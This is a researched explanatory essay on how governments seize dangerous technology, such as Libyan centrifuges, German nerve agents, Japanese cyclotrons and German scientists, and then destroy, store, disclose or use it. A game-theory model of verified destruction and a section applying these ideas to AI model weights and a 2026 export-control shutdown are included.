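# When authorities seize dangerous technology and keep it for their own use

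## What counts as seizure and what can be done with seized technology

Governments sometimes take control of a technology because they judge it too dangerous to leave with its owner, who may be an enemy army, a smuggler, a defeated state or a company. *Seizure* means taking that control by capture, confiscation, forced transfer or covert purchase. *Disposal* means what the authority then does with the technology, which may be to destroy it, store it unused, disclose it or use it. States have often kept what they seized, and some have used it, even though the danger that justified the seizure would seem to be a reason to destroy it.

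### Libya's centrifuges

When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, the programme's equipment included centrifuges bought from a Pakistani smuggling network. These machines spin at high speed to enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. The United States moved the equipment to the Y-12 weapons complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where President George W. Bush viewed it in July 2004. In a speech there, he called the equipment dangerous and told the staff that the world was better off because it was "safely in your care" (White House, *President Bush Discusses Progress in the War on Terror*, 2004). The nuclear equipment was in storage, whereas thousands of Libya's chemical munitions, by his account, no longer existed.

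D'Ascanio (2015), *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints a 2012 New York Times report on a secret American programme against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. According to participants in the programme, officials borrowed some of the centrifuges that Libya had surrendered as a proliferation danger and used them for "destructive testing" of a computer worm, later known as Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel had developed. The worm lay hidden for days or weeks and then made the machines speed up or slow down so abruptly that they broke. The attackers went on to use it at Natanz, and in 2010 a programming error let it escape and spread around the world.

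In December 2009, American officials told Saif Gaddafi, the Libyan leader's son, that any centrifuges sent to the United States "were destroyed", according to the arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis in *On Spinning Libyan Centrifuges*. But in 2005 the manager of Y-12 had told a reporter that staff were "setting them up and operating them", partly to learn how close other countries might be to bomb-grade material. Both statements could be true, since a centrifuge that breaks in a destructive test has been destroyed, but Gaddafi is unlikely to have understood the word that way.

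### Ways of gaining control

Bush described Libya's handover as voluntary, but it followed an interception. In the autumn of 2003, a ship was carrying nuclear equipment to Tripoli when German and Italian authorities, acting on an American tip, diverted it to an Italian port and confiscated the cargo. Cases often mix routes like this. Separating the routes is still useful because each gives the authority a different kind of control.

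Wartime capture gives a state the most complete control over seized technology. Lawyers call captured property booty of war, a term that the ICRC's *Booty of war* defines broadly enough to cover weapons, equipment, vehicles and other goods. Govern (2022) explains in *Licit War Trophies as a Means of Preserving Art and Culture* that the capturing state becomes the owner of enemy military property. It owes the previous owner nothing, and the soldier who took the property has no claim to it. The US Army handbook that Govern cites defines confiscation as the "permanent taking or destruction" of such property, with no preference between the two. Under Article 53 of the 1907 Hague Regulations (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library text), an occupying army may also seize privately owned arms, but must return them and settle compensation when peace comes.

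In the United States, at least, criminal confiscation happens in two steps: officers seize the property, and a later forfeiture order makes the government its owner. Between the two, the Department of Justice's *Use And Disposition Of Seized And Forfeited Property* forbids department staff to use the property, even for official business, with narrow exceptions such as court permission to keep a seized ranch running. After the final order, the executive branch, not the court, decides what to do with the property. The federal drug-forfeiture statute, published on govinfo, lets the Attorney General keep it for official use, transfer it to another agency, or sell it if it is not harmful to the public. Forfeited drugs can also go to medical or scientific users, according to the federal appeals court decision *Thomas Taylor v. United States of America* (Fourth Circuit, 1977), but the government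 cannot sell drugs in the most restricted class.

In a forced transfer, the owner hands the technology over under a treaty or a threat, and the terms determine how much control the authority gets. Those terms can cover knowledge as well as objects. Article 169 of the Treaty of Versailles, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V of the Versailles Treaty* (1919), obliged Germany to surrender its surplus arms within two months so that the victors could destroy them or make them useless. For arms of foreign origin, the victors reserved the right to "decide as to their disposal". Article 171 banned Germany from making or importing poison gas, and Article 172 gave it three months to tell the victors how it had made every explosive and toxic substance that it had used, or prepared for use, in the war.

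Covert purchase relies on concealing the real buyer. The CIA acquired some Soviet equipment by secret arrangement, including a new Mi-8 transport helicopter in 1965, according to Warrior Maven's *How the CIA Seized Russian Weapons Systems*. The buyer gets a working specimen and time to study it. It may learn a great deal while depriving the rival of almost nothing, since the rival keeps its other specimens and the factory.

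A *shutdown order* is a legal order that stops a technology's use or distribution but leaves it with its owner, so it is not strictly a seizure. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic disabled two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them on national security grounds (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites legal commentators who regarded this as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running AI model. A shutdown order can stop the owner from serving customers, but it does not by itself let the authority run, copy or take apart the technology.

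### The four disposals

Once an authority has control, each disposal buys something and risks something:

- Destruction removes the seized item for good and ends the cost of guarding it, but it also removes evidence and anything that defenders might have learned.
- Storage keeps the choice open, at the price of indefinite *custody* (holding and guarding the thing), during which it may leak or drift into use.
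- Disclosure lets everyone who is exposed to the danger prepare for it, and informs attackers at the same moment.
- Use gives the captor the thing's value, but it puts the thing into more hands and gives the captor a reason to want further seizures.

Others may also doubt that a captor has destroyed the technology, as the Libyan exchange suggests. *Verified destruction* is destruction that an outside party can check, so the captor's word alone is not enough.

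The choice between disclosure and use is sharpest in software. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that can be used to break a program's security, and an *exploit* is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to break into a system. A government that tells the software's maker about a flaw helps protect every user, but it may lose its way into an adversary's computers. Some governments run an *equities review*, a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it.

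Storage costs can also determine what happens to seized technology. Export Law Blog describes a case in which US Customs destroyed seized weapons parts because they cost too much to store, after repeatedly calling the prosecutor and hearing nothing back. The parts were the central evidence in the prosecution, and a court eventually dismissed the arms charges because the resulting delays had denied the defendant a speedy trial.

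Storage is the least stable of the four. Frank Munger, the reporter who heard the 2005 remark at Y-12, kept asking what had happened to the Libyan equipment. Through August 2008, according to Lewis, officials answered that it was "awaiting disposition" or that nothing had changed. From May 2009 they answered "no comment". But according to the account D'Ascanio reprints, centrifuges at Natanz were already spinning out of control in 2008, after tests on the Libyan machines. The borrowed machines may have been a small part of the collection, so the official answer was perhaps accurate for the rest, but an outsider could not tell from it whether the equipment was being stored or used.

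### Stocks, information and skill

How much a captor gains and the former owner loses depends on the kind of thing seized. A physical stock can be counted or weighed, and only one party can have it at a time. In June 2004 the US Departments of Energy and Defense airlifted 1.77 metric tons of low-enriched uranium and about 1,000 highly radioactive sources out of Iraq, according to the official statement *U.S. Removes Nuclear and Radiological Materials from Iraq* (2004). The announced aim was to keep the material out of dangerous hands. This is an example of *denial*, which means taking or keeping a technology so that a rival cannot have it. Denial can succeed even if the captor never uses or examines what it took.

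A seizure often both denies technology to an opponent and benefits the side that takes it. During the American Civil War, the Union used captured property to shrink the enemy's resources and add to its own, according to a passage by the historian James G. Randall that Govern quotes. Something similar happened off the west coast of Korea in July 1951, after a MiG-15, a Soviet-designed fighter, had crashed in shallow water. Warrior Maven reports that Communist forces tried to salvage the wreck, but an American and British task force reached it under fire, recovered almost the whole aircraft and shipped it to the United States for analysis.

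Information can be copied without taking the original. In the early 1960s the CIA "borrowed" a Soviet Luna satellite on display in Mexico and photographed it, so the agency could learn from the object without keeping it. Copying also makes destruction less effective, because burning one copy of a formula removes the danger only if no other copy exists and nobody remembers it.

A captor with a complete machine may still be unable to run it without *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people have but that documents and equipment do not fully record. The Libyan centrifuges may be an example, though the evidence is mixed. Lewis quotes a New York Times report that Oak Ridge shipped some of them to England for joint tests, where specialists "failed hopelessly" to make them spin properly. He also cites a book by Douglas Frantz and Catherine Collins in which scientists at the enrichment company Urenco,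 in the Netherlands, tested sample components and found that they worked. Both accounts could be right, because working components do not guarantee a working centrifuge, but Lewis allows that the stories may be muddled. The manager's remark about operating the machines is also evidence against a total failure. Iran struggled with the same crude design but had about 5,000 centrifuges spinning at Natanz by 2010, which suggests that practice provided skill that the hardware alone could not.

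### What an AI model consists of

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train one by feeding vast amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly changing the numbers to improve the network's outputs. The finished numbers are the *model weights*, and anyone with suitable hardware and software can use them to run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that producing a frontier model's weights through training costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

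Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that training takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. The finished model can run on a few GPUs. The weights of the top open models, whose developers publish them, come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Many copies exist before anyone steals or publishes anything, because developers train a model as many instances on different hardware and save intermediate versions. That is one reason nobody can yet prove to an outsider that every copy is gone.

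Most customers of the leading companies never hold a model's weights, because the model runs on the company's servers. The company can therefore cut off every customer at once, and a government can compel it to do so through an administrative order, at any time and without notice, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Such an order does not affect copies of the weights held elsewhere. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A thief could also remove the safeguards from stolen weights and redistribute an unrestricted version, a risk that *AI Security Priorities* also describes.

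Seized model weights would be more like the German formulas of 1919 than the Iraqi uranium, because a government could use a copy without stopping anyone else from using the model. Weights are closer to a working machine than a formula is, since whoever runs them does not need to repeat the training.

### The main cases and what they leave out

| What the authority took or stopped | Authority | Route | Disposal | Source |
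| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German surplus arms and the methods for making toxic substances, 1919 | Victors of the First World War | Forced transfer | Treaty terms: destroy the arms, disclose the methods to the victors | Nuremberg Trials Project |
| Wreck of a MiG-15 fighter, 1951 | United States and Britain | Wartime capture | Use: analysis in the United States | Warrior Maven |
| Libyan centrifuges, from 2003 | United States | Handover under pressure | Storage, then use in weapons tests | D'Ascanio; Lewis |
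| Iraqi uranium and radioactive sources, 2004 | United States | Removal after the invasion | Removal to the United States, for denial | *U.S. Removes Nuclear and Radiological Materials from Iraq* |
| Illegally imported weapons parts | US Customs | Criminal seizure | Destruction, to save storage costs | Export Law Blog |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government | Shutdown order | None: the models stayed with Anthropic, which disabled customer access | DiMolfetta |

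A list like this cannot show how often captors keep what they take, because famous cases over-represent exploitation. Exploitation produces test reports, new weapons and people who can describe what happened, while quiet destruction may leave only a line in a storage log. The weapons parts are on record because a prosecution collapsed. Otherwise, few people would have heard of them.

Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it hides an unknown number of cases. Intelligence agencies call the study of captured and acquired equipment Foreign Military Exploitation, and the National Security Archive's *From Captured MiGs to Space "Junk"* attributes the scarcity of writing about it largely to a lack of declassified records. The use of the Libyan centrifuges became public through an indiscreet plant manager, a stubborn local reporter and officials who talked to a newspaper. The known cases are therefore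 good evidence of how captors use what they hold, but not of how often they do so.

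## Why German nerve agents were kept and Japanese cyclotrons destroyed

In April 1945, British and American armies advancing through Germany found nerve agents, a class of chemical weapon that neither country had, and shipped thousands of tons of them home. That November, American soldiers in Japan dismantled four cyclotrons, which were used for nuclear physics research, and dumped them at sea. If danger had been the only concern, one would expect the weapons to have been destroyed and the laboratory equipment kept. Military value and rivalry with the Soviet Union explain much of what happened to the nerve agents. A misunderstood order may explain the destruction of the cyclotrons better than any strategy does.

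### What the Allies did with the gas

Nerve agents are poisons that disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles. According to Kirby's *Nerve Gas* (2006), an army journal's history of the American programme, Gerhard Schrader, a pesticide chemist at the German firm I.G. Farben, discovered the first of them, tabun, in 1936, and sarin followed. By 1942 Germany had a tabun factory at Dyhernfurth in Silesia. The British interrogated a German chemist with first-hand knowledge of sarin in 1943, but the Allies did not grasp what Germany had until they began to overrun its chemical depots in 1945.

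Those depots held about 250,000 tons of chemical weapons. The Allies destroyed most of these weapons because they contained agents, such as mustard gas, that the Allies already had in abundance. They kept the nerve agents, which they did not know how to make. Britain took 14,000 tons of tabun munitions, and the United States took the sarin and a large amount of tabun.

The Allies first considered using the captured German gas against Japan. In July 1945 a press report, *German Poison Gas*, described thousands of tons of gas at Raubkammer, a German testing station, and said that the British had not decided whether to keep it until Japan's defeat or dump it in the mid-Atlantic. American plans for retaliation if Japan used gas called for 5,181,000 bombs filled with long-lasting agents, but only 855,000 were available. The US Chemical Warfare Service hoped that German weapons would make up the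 shortfall. According to Kirby, it had captured 23,000 tons of tabun in aerial bombs and 6,000 tons in artillery shells, and it sent 8,000 tons of these munitions to Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland for trials. (Germany made perhaps 12,000 to 15,000 tons of tabun in the whole war, so these figures probably include the weight of the bombs and shells.) After disappointing trials, the service concluded that tabun was suitable for harassing an enemy but not for retaliation.

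Soviet forces occupied Dyhernfurth, dismantled the nerve agent factory there and shipped it home. Kirby writes that German scientists fell into Soviet hands too. In 1952 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had about 18,000 metric tons of tabun. The estimate could have been far off, but American planners had to take it into account.

In the end, German chemistry contributed more to Western arsenals than the German bombs themselves did. The US Army adopted sarin as a standard weapon in 1948 and manufactured it from 1953 to 1957. When Britain asked for 2,500 tons in 1953, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff refused because production did not yet cover their own requirements. Britain also made sarin in secret at its own plant during the Cold War (Walsh, 2017, *The Secret History Behind England’s Deadly Sarin Gas Plant*).

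The United States nearly deployed the captured bombs in the Korean War anyway, after storing them for seven years. US Air Force officials learned of the bombs by chance in November 1952, when they noticed 2,171 of them at a sarin trial in Utah. The Army then told the officials that it had another 60,000 to 70,000 in Colorado. They decided at once that tabun could serve until sarin was ready, and by January the Air Force was testing it in weapons designed for sarin. By June 1953 its units in the Far East were due to receive 400 tons of tabun weapons for use in retaliation. The shipment stayed in the United States only because it might have complicated the truce talks.

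Britain had more trouble storing its share of almost 71,000 bombs. The Royal Air Force stacked them in the open on the runways of a disused airfield at Llandwrog, in north Wales, expecting the wind to disperse any leak. In July 1947, staff found that the bombs were fuzed and that some were leaking. Crews made 500 safe each week, a rate at which the whole stock would take almost three years. The bombs kept deteriorating in the damp, and in 1951 the air force put up 21 hangars to shelter them. By June 1954 the authorities had concluded that the bombs had no military value and would only become more of a liability. In Operation Sandcastle they loaded the bombs onto three old ships and sank the ships north-west of Ireland, disposing of 16,000 bombs in July 1955 and the rest in May and July 1956.

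### What happened to the cyclotrons

A cyclotron uses a magnet and a rapidly alternating voltage to accelerate charged particles in a widening spiral until they are fast enough to break up atomic nuclei or make radioactive isotopes for medicine and biology. Yoshio Nishina built the first one outside the United States in 1937 at RIKEN, a research institute in Tokyo. Craddock writes in *Cyclotrons and FFAGs* that Ernest Lawrence, the cyclotron's American inventor, advised him. By 1945 Nishina also had a much larger cyclotron, Osaka University had one, and Kyoto University had completed only the magnet of another.

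The Americans had some reason to suspect Nishina. He had led research on an atomic bomb for the Japanese army. According to the Nuclear Museum, the army authorised the project in April 1941, but his team initially concluded that a bomb was not technically feasible. Some historians think he used the army's interest mainly to get money for his cyclotrons.

The occupation's rules did not require the cyclotrons to be destroyed. *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan* (Low, 2006) describes instructions from September 1945 to destroy or scrap enemy equipment unless it was new enough to deserve study, useful to American forces or suited to peacetime civilian use. A cyclotron could plausibly have qualified under the last exemption. In October, Nishina asked for permission to run one for research in biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. The occupation authorities agreed, then referred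 the matter to Washington and withdrew the permission. Low thinks Nishina's request prompted the destruction.

On 24 November, army engineers began dismantling the cyclotrons in Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto. Nishina pleaded with the team, saying the machine had taken ten years of his life and had nothing to do with bombs. The army dumped the parts in Tokyo Bay and Osaka Bay. Early reports listed five cyclotrons because soldiers had mistaken another piece of equipment at Osaka for one.

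American scientists were furious about the destruction of the cyclotrons, and some of the angriest had worked on the atomic bomb. The Manawatu Times' *Wanton Act of Barbarism Alleged* (1945) reported that an association of scientists at Oak Ridge, one of the bomb project's main sites, called the destruction "wanton and stupid" and likened it to the German burning of the Louvain library. They argued that a cyclotron is used to discover facts about nature and does not produce bombs, and that Japan had given up its atomic work long before Germany's surrender. Time also quoted them as saying that people who could not tell a research machine from a 16-inch gun "have no place in positions of authority". In December, Alan Valentine, the president of the University of Rochester, made a broader objection in a speech reported in a clipping preserved with Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*.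 He pointed out that the German dye industry had introduced both mustard gas and sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, and argued that if destroying cyclotrons was logical, so was destroying every enemy library.

Some Allied governments had a more practical complaint, because they wanted the equipment. On 27 November, Australia's Department of External Affairs (1945) reminded its legation in Washington that it had asked for the cyclotrons as reparations and had told the army so on 8 November. In an earlier cable, the department had called the 60-inch machine especially desirable and argued that Australia had a strong claim because Britain and the United States already had several cyclotrons. China had also asked about scientific equipment in the defeated countries, to make up for its wartime losses. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Acting Political Adviser in Japan*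 (1945) treated such requests as a matter for purchase or negotiated reparations.

On 28 November, General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo said that "a higher authority" had specifically ordered the destruction, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Destruction of Cyclotrons* (1945). The order had come from Washington. Low traces it to the office of General Leslie Groves, the head of the atomic bomb project, who had asked a member of his staff to "secure" the cyclotrons. Someone apparently took this to mean that they should be destroyed, and the request went through the office of the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, to MacArthur. Craddock's simpler account is that the Secretary authorised the destruction at Groves's prompting and admitted after the protests that it was a mistake.

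The United States officially answered Australia on 20 January 1946, in a note printed with Acheson's *The Secretary of State to the Australian Minister (Eggleston)*. The American government said that MacArthur had acted on a specific War Department order, which the department had issued without "the thorough consideration which the subject deserved", and expressed regret. The occupation also recruited two physicists, Gerald Fox and Harry Kelly, who arrived that month to supervise Japanese science with some understanding of the equipment.

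### A game with two captors

A simple game-theory model helps distinguish strategy from accident. Suppose that captors A and B each hold part of the same captured weapon, and each must destroy or keep its share without knowing what the other will do. Each would most like to be the only one with the weapon, would next prefer that neither had it, then that both did, and would least like to be the only one without it. The scores below follow this order.

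| | B destroys | B keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A destroys** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A keeps** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B destroys its share, A gets 4 by keeping and 3 by destroying. If B keeps its share, A gets 2 by keeping and 1 by destroying. A therefore does better by keeping its share, whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both keep their shares and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had destroyed them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

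Now add inspection. Let *q* be the chance that a captor that keeps its share is found out, and *p* the penalty it then suffers, measured on the same scale. Keeping now costs *q* times *p* on average. When the other side destroys, a lone keeper expects 4 − *qp*, against 3 for destroying, so destroying is better when

4 − *qp* < 3, which means *qp* > 1.

Above that threshold, a bargain in which both sides destroy the technology is stable, because neither gains by breaking it. With a penalty of 5, the chance of detection has to exceed 0.2. A captor that cheats expects 3.5 if the chance is 0.1, which is more than an honest captor gets, and 2.5 if the chance is 0.3, which is less. If the penalty is less than 1, even certain detection does not deter cheating.

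The result depends on who imposes the penalty. Suppose an outside body punishes every keeper. When the other side keeps, keeping yields 2 − *qp* and destroying yields 1. The threshold is the same as when the other side destroys, so above it each captor should destroy its share regardless of what the other does. But if only the other captor can punish, and a captor that has kept its own share cannot, then each side still does best to keep when the other keeps. Mutual destruction would last once reached, but the two sides might never reach it.

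Inspections that are good enough for a mediocre weapon can fail for a more valuable one. If being the only keeper is worth 6 instead of 4, mutual destruction is stable only when *qp* exceeds 3. With a penalty of 5, the chance of detection must then be above 0.6.

### How well the game fits

The game gives the right outcome for the nerve agents. The Western allies and the Soviets could not inspect each other's depots, and the disarmament agreements that obliged the United States to destroy its chemical arsenal came decades later. Both *q* and *p* were close to zero, and both sides kept their nerve agents.

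Given the timing, rivalry with the Soviet Union seems to explain why the Americans went on to build on the captured work better than it explains why anyone shipped the bombs home. In the summer of 1945, British and American officials were thinking about Japan, and a chemical shortage in a war still under way was reason enough to keep German bombs. After Japan surrendered, the United States did not rush to build a nerve-agent arsenal. Kirby says the effort got no national priority until the Korean War and a review by an advisory committee.

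The evidence is stronger for military value as the explanation, because the German depots allowed something close to a controlled comparison. The same captors, facing the same rivals in the same months, destroyed mustard gas but kept tabun and sarin. The main difference was that they already had plenty of mustard gas. Britain's later decision to sink the tabun also supports this explanation. It did so after its experts had stopped seeing any military value in the tabun, even though relations with the Soviet Union gave it no obvious reason to relax.

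The United States was the only captor that mattered in Japan, because its forces controlled the laboratories. If it destroyed the cyclotrons, no rival would be left with a seized one. It also had little use for them, since it had cyclotrons already. In the game, it therefore had almost no temptation to keep them. It would lose little by destroying them, but destruction was not necessarily sensible. It could have left the machines under guard, let Nishina make isotopes under supervision, or given them to Australia. The model leaves out these options because it only allows a captor to keep or destroy what it seizes.

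It also doesn't allow for blunders. If Groves's office really meant "secure", nobody intended the cyclotrons to be destroyed, and no set of payoffs explains the outcome. A misunderstanding was also a convenient explanation for a department under attack from its own scientists, which is some reason for caution. The reason given in the press in the first days, that Japan must not do research in fields connected with war, sounds like a policy. But the formal expression of regret to Australia and the rule that would have allowed an exemption both make an error more likely than a considered decision to destroy.

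A captor may be more likely to destroy seized technology by mistake when it has no use for the technology itself. The Chemical Warfare Service wanted the tabun, so someone would probably have objected to a mistaken order to destroy it before the order was carried out. No American service wanted the cyclotrons. Japanese physicists and the Australian government did, but neither had a place in the chain of command between Washington and Tokyo. This inference rests on two cases that differ in many other ways.

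### The arguments for keeping

Captors commonly justify keeping a weapon as a way to deny it to rivals, which in 1945 increasingly meant keeping German technology from the Soviet Union. Denial is a good reason to seize a weapon but a weak reason to store it, because dumping a bomb in the Atlantic keeps it from a rival just as effectively as storing it in Wales. It justifies keeping only what the captor cannot or will not destroy. German rocket and aviation specialists were the obvious example, since the practical way to deny their skills to a rival was to employ them.

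Denying a rival a technology also fails when the rival has another source. Removing tabun bombs from western Germany did not deprive the Soviets of the factory they had taken from Silesia. In Japan, the scientists who had built and run the cyclotrons still had their knowledge after the machines were destroyed. RIKEN, which still describes the destruction as a mistake, had a small cyclotron again in 1952. Osaka completed a new one in 1954 and Kyoto in 1955. Replacing the cyclotrons that the United States had destroyed took seven to ten years, partly because Japan was poor and the occupation continued to ban atomic research.

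Defence is a much better reason. If an enemy may have a weapon, soldiers and doctors need masks that stop it, instruments that detect it and treatments that work, and nobody can be confident of any of these without testing them against the real agent. Destroying the Western stock in 1945 would have left the Soviet factory and its scientists untouched and left Western researchers ignorant of a poison that their own troops might face. When the captured gas reached Porton, Britain's chemical warfare laboratory, the staff did not know what the compound was or how it harmed the body, according to the journalist Evans. In the game, being the only one to destroy has a low score of 1 in large part because that side might then face a weapon it has never studied.

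The argument is sound, but it does not justify everything the captors did. A defensive laboratory needs samples and the ability to make more, but not 71,000 bombs or the four years of sarin production that the Americans began in 1953 for retaliation. Research into how an agent harms people is also hard to confine to defence, because mask designers and attackers both need to know what dose is harmful.

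The research also had victims. Evans reports that Porton tested the unidentified gas on people within two weeks of its discovery, and that a later experiment sent 56 men into gas chambers to find the smallest amount of sarin that would produce a reaction. In May 1953 an airman, Ronald Maddison, volunteered for tests there after being told, according to Walsh, that they were research into the common cold. The tests killed him, and the inquest into his death reopened 51 years later.

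Destroying every German bomb also would not have removed the need for defensive research. In 1953, British researchers told the Americans about a new class of nerve agents discovered by two chemists at a commercial company, Imperial Chemical Industries. These agents were several times more toxic than the German ones when inhaled and hundreds of times more potent as a liquid on the skin. The United States was producing a weapon from that class by 1961.

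## What the victors gained from German scientists, documents and patents

Besides weapons, the victors of 1945 took thousands of specialists from Germany, by hiring or removing them, and copied millions of industrial documents. The United States had already confiscated thousands of German patents during the First World War. The rocket specialists saved their new employers a few years of work. The documents and patents were less useful than their number suggested, or took longer to become useful, because they were hard to use without the people who knew the work.

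### How Operation Paperclip worked

The search for scientists began before Germany surrendered. In February 1945 the Allied high command set up T-Forces, teams of combat troops, engineers, interrogators and translators who secured laboratories and factories as the armies advanced. By June these teams had more than 2,000 members, and they examined some 5,000 targets. They sent the most interesting prisoners to interrogation centres such as Dustbin, which ended up in a castle near Frankfurt.

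A German register of scientists helped the Allies decide whom to look for. Werner Osenberg, an engineer who ran the planning office of the Reich Research Council, had compiled it so that the government could recall scientists from the front for weapons research. It had 15,000 names, according to *How Operation Paperclip brought Nazi scientists to the U.S.* (DJangi, 2025). As the Allies approached, officials at Bonn University tore it up and tried to flush it down a toilet. A Polish laboratory technician found pieces of it there, and they reached British and then American intelligence. Major Robert Staver of the US Army used them to draw up his own list, with Wernher von Braun, the leading engineer behind the V-2 ballistic missile, at the top.

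Staver had meant only to interview the rocket specialists. After hearing what they knew, he urged Washington in May 1945 to bring 100 of the 400 in custody to the United States, arguing they could help in the war against Japan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a secret recruitment programme that July, first called Overcast and later Paperclip. The army offered one-year contracts, which 127 rocket specialists accepted, and von Braun arrived with the first group of seven in September. A year later President Truman approved an expansion to 1,000 people. More than 1,500 eventually came, and most of them became American citizens.

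The programme was supposed to keep out committed Nazis, so recruiters officially checked whether each candidate belonged to the Nazi Party or sympathised with its main principles. But most of the scientists had been members of the party or of a banned organisation such as the SS, according to Brian Crim, a historian whom DJangi interviewed. Officers therefore put a paper clip on the files of the men they wanted, which gave the programme its name. Crim says the clip meant that investigators should give the record only a cursory look. He adds that the public histories of many famous recruits were "whitewashed from the start", and that journalists uncovered some of the details only in the 1970s and 1980s.

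Von Braun's team first worked in Texas and New Mexico, where the army was test-firing captured V-2s. In 1950 he and more than 130 colleagues moved to Huntsville, Alabama, where they developed the Redstone and Jupiter missiles. They joined NASA in 1960 and worked on the Saturn rockets that took astronauts to the Moon. Other recruits worked on high-speed flight, aviation medicine and synthetic fuel. These achievements don't show what the United States would have achieved without the recruits. Crim estimates that von Braun saved the country "a few years" of missile development. He adds that many experts question how much the space programme needed the German team.

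The Americans also denied the Soviets many specialists whom they never employed themselves. In June 1945, days before handing Saxony and Thuringia to the Soviets, they ordered scientists and technicians there to report with their families and whatever luggage they could carry. By 1947 they had moved about 1,800 specialists and 3,700 relatives. Most ended up in villages with no laboratories or jobs for them. They lived on stipends and had to report to the police twice a week to keep them from leaving. The historian John Gimbel concluded that the evacuation deprived Germany's recovery of some of the country's best minds for three years. In 1948 the United States paid the evacuees 69.5 million Reichsmarks in compensation, but a currency reform soon wiped out most of its value.

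### The Soviet removals

The Soviets at first kept their German specialists at work in Germany. In July 1945 they opened an institute in Bleicherode, Thuringia, where 12 Germans under Soviet officers began to reconstruct the V-2's control system. Within a year the rocket works in the area had more than 6,000 German employees. The work violated the Allied ban on German weapons development, which was one reason Stalin decided to move it to the Soviet Union. Some Soviet officials objected that the move would bring competitors into the country. FIAT, the American agency in charge of investigating German industry, similarly objected that Paperclip's recruits would learn American methods and take them home.

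In the early hours of 22 October 1946, Soviet officers arrived at specialists' homes across the Soviet zone with interpreters and armed soldiers. The engineer Fritz Karl Preikschat recalled an interpreter telling him, "You are being mobilized to work in Russia", while half a dozen men with machine guns surrounded him. The operation used 92 trains and took more than 2,500 specialists and about 4,000 relatives. More than half of the specialists worked on aircraft, jet engines or anti-aircraft missiles.

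The German specialists earned more than their Soviet colleagues, but most had no employment contracts or personal papers. One group of rocket engineers lived on an island, Gorodomlya. Soviet engineers used the Germans to master the V-2 and then largely stopped consulting them. By the end of 1947 the Soviet and German engineers had launched rebuilt V-2s, and a year later the designer Sergei Korolev launched the R-1, a Soviet-made version. The Germans went home between 1950 and 1958, most of them before 1954. Soviet officials forbade them to take documents and told them to keep their years in the country secret.

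The Soviet approach suggests that a country may need captured experts only until its own engineers have learned from them. The United States kept von Braun for decades, but the Soviet Union sent its Germans home and still launched the first satellite, in 1957. This supports Crim's doubts about the Germans' long-term importance, though it is also evidence that they were valuable at the start. German scientists also helped the Soviet atomic bomb project, as did seized uranium, which the Soviets themselves estimated saved them at least a year.

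### Three billion pages

The largest part of the effort went into collecting documents. *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (O'Reagan 2014), the dissertation behind his book *Taking Nazi Technology*, describes how American companies lent technical staff to the government, which gave them uniforms and a nominal rank equivalent to colonel. They toured German plants for two or three months, questioned managers, marked papers for microfilming and were then supposed to write reports. Britain ran a parallel programme, the British Intelligence Objectives Sub-committee (BIOS), which by its own count sent about 10,000 investigators, compared with the Americans' 600.

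In August 1945 Truman ordered the "prompt, public, free and general dissemination" of what the investigators found. Much of this material was therefore published. One of the main buyers was a rival, the Soviet Union, which spent an estimated $400,000 a year on the reports.

The investigators copied far more than anyone could read. FIAT estimated that for just 67 plants, its staff would have to screen 3 billion pages and select 33 million, which would take about eleven years. They scaled back the plan, but the Americans still reportedly shipped home 55 tons of documents (Cassidy, 2019, *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*).

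In 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accused the United States and Britain of taking $10 billion in hidden reparations this way. He had a motive to choose a large figure, since the Soviet Union wanted the same sum from Germany. But Gimbel, whose 1990 book *Science, Technology, and Reparations* revived the subject, thought the figure was "probably not far from the mark", though he admitted that any exact value was speculative. In its final report, FIAT also put the benefit to American industry in the billions and guessed that the country would get back 1,000 times what it had spent, but the agency was assessing its own work, so its estimates may not be reliable.

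O'Reagan thinks such estimates are mistaken because they tend to count what German firms had spent on research as an American gain. Suppose a firm spent a million marks developing a process and an American investigator filmed the results. The firm still has the process. It loses only if a competitor uses the copy, and the Americans gain only if someone reads the film, understands it and can apply it in an American factory.

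The captured documents often went unused. The head of one British processing unit reported in 1946 that the share of documents with real value to industry was "possibly not higher than 5%". Customers in the United States waited more than a year for documents they had ordered. Microfilm rolls held hundreds or thousands of pages, usually in German, and were labelled with little more than the name of the industry. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, researchers who went back to the captured files on synthetic fuel found many of them untranslated and largely untouched.

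Many investigators also found less to learn than they had expected. The trade journal *American Machinist* complained that fewer than one report in ten contained data useful to American industry. A mission that inspected German synthetic rubber plants found American processes superior in many respects. Some of these judgments may have been self-serving. American machine-tool makers, for instance, worried that a public display of captured German machines would make their own look worse. O'Reagan considers such motives a minor factor, because the disappointment appears in letters from so many firms and in so many publications.

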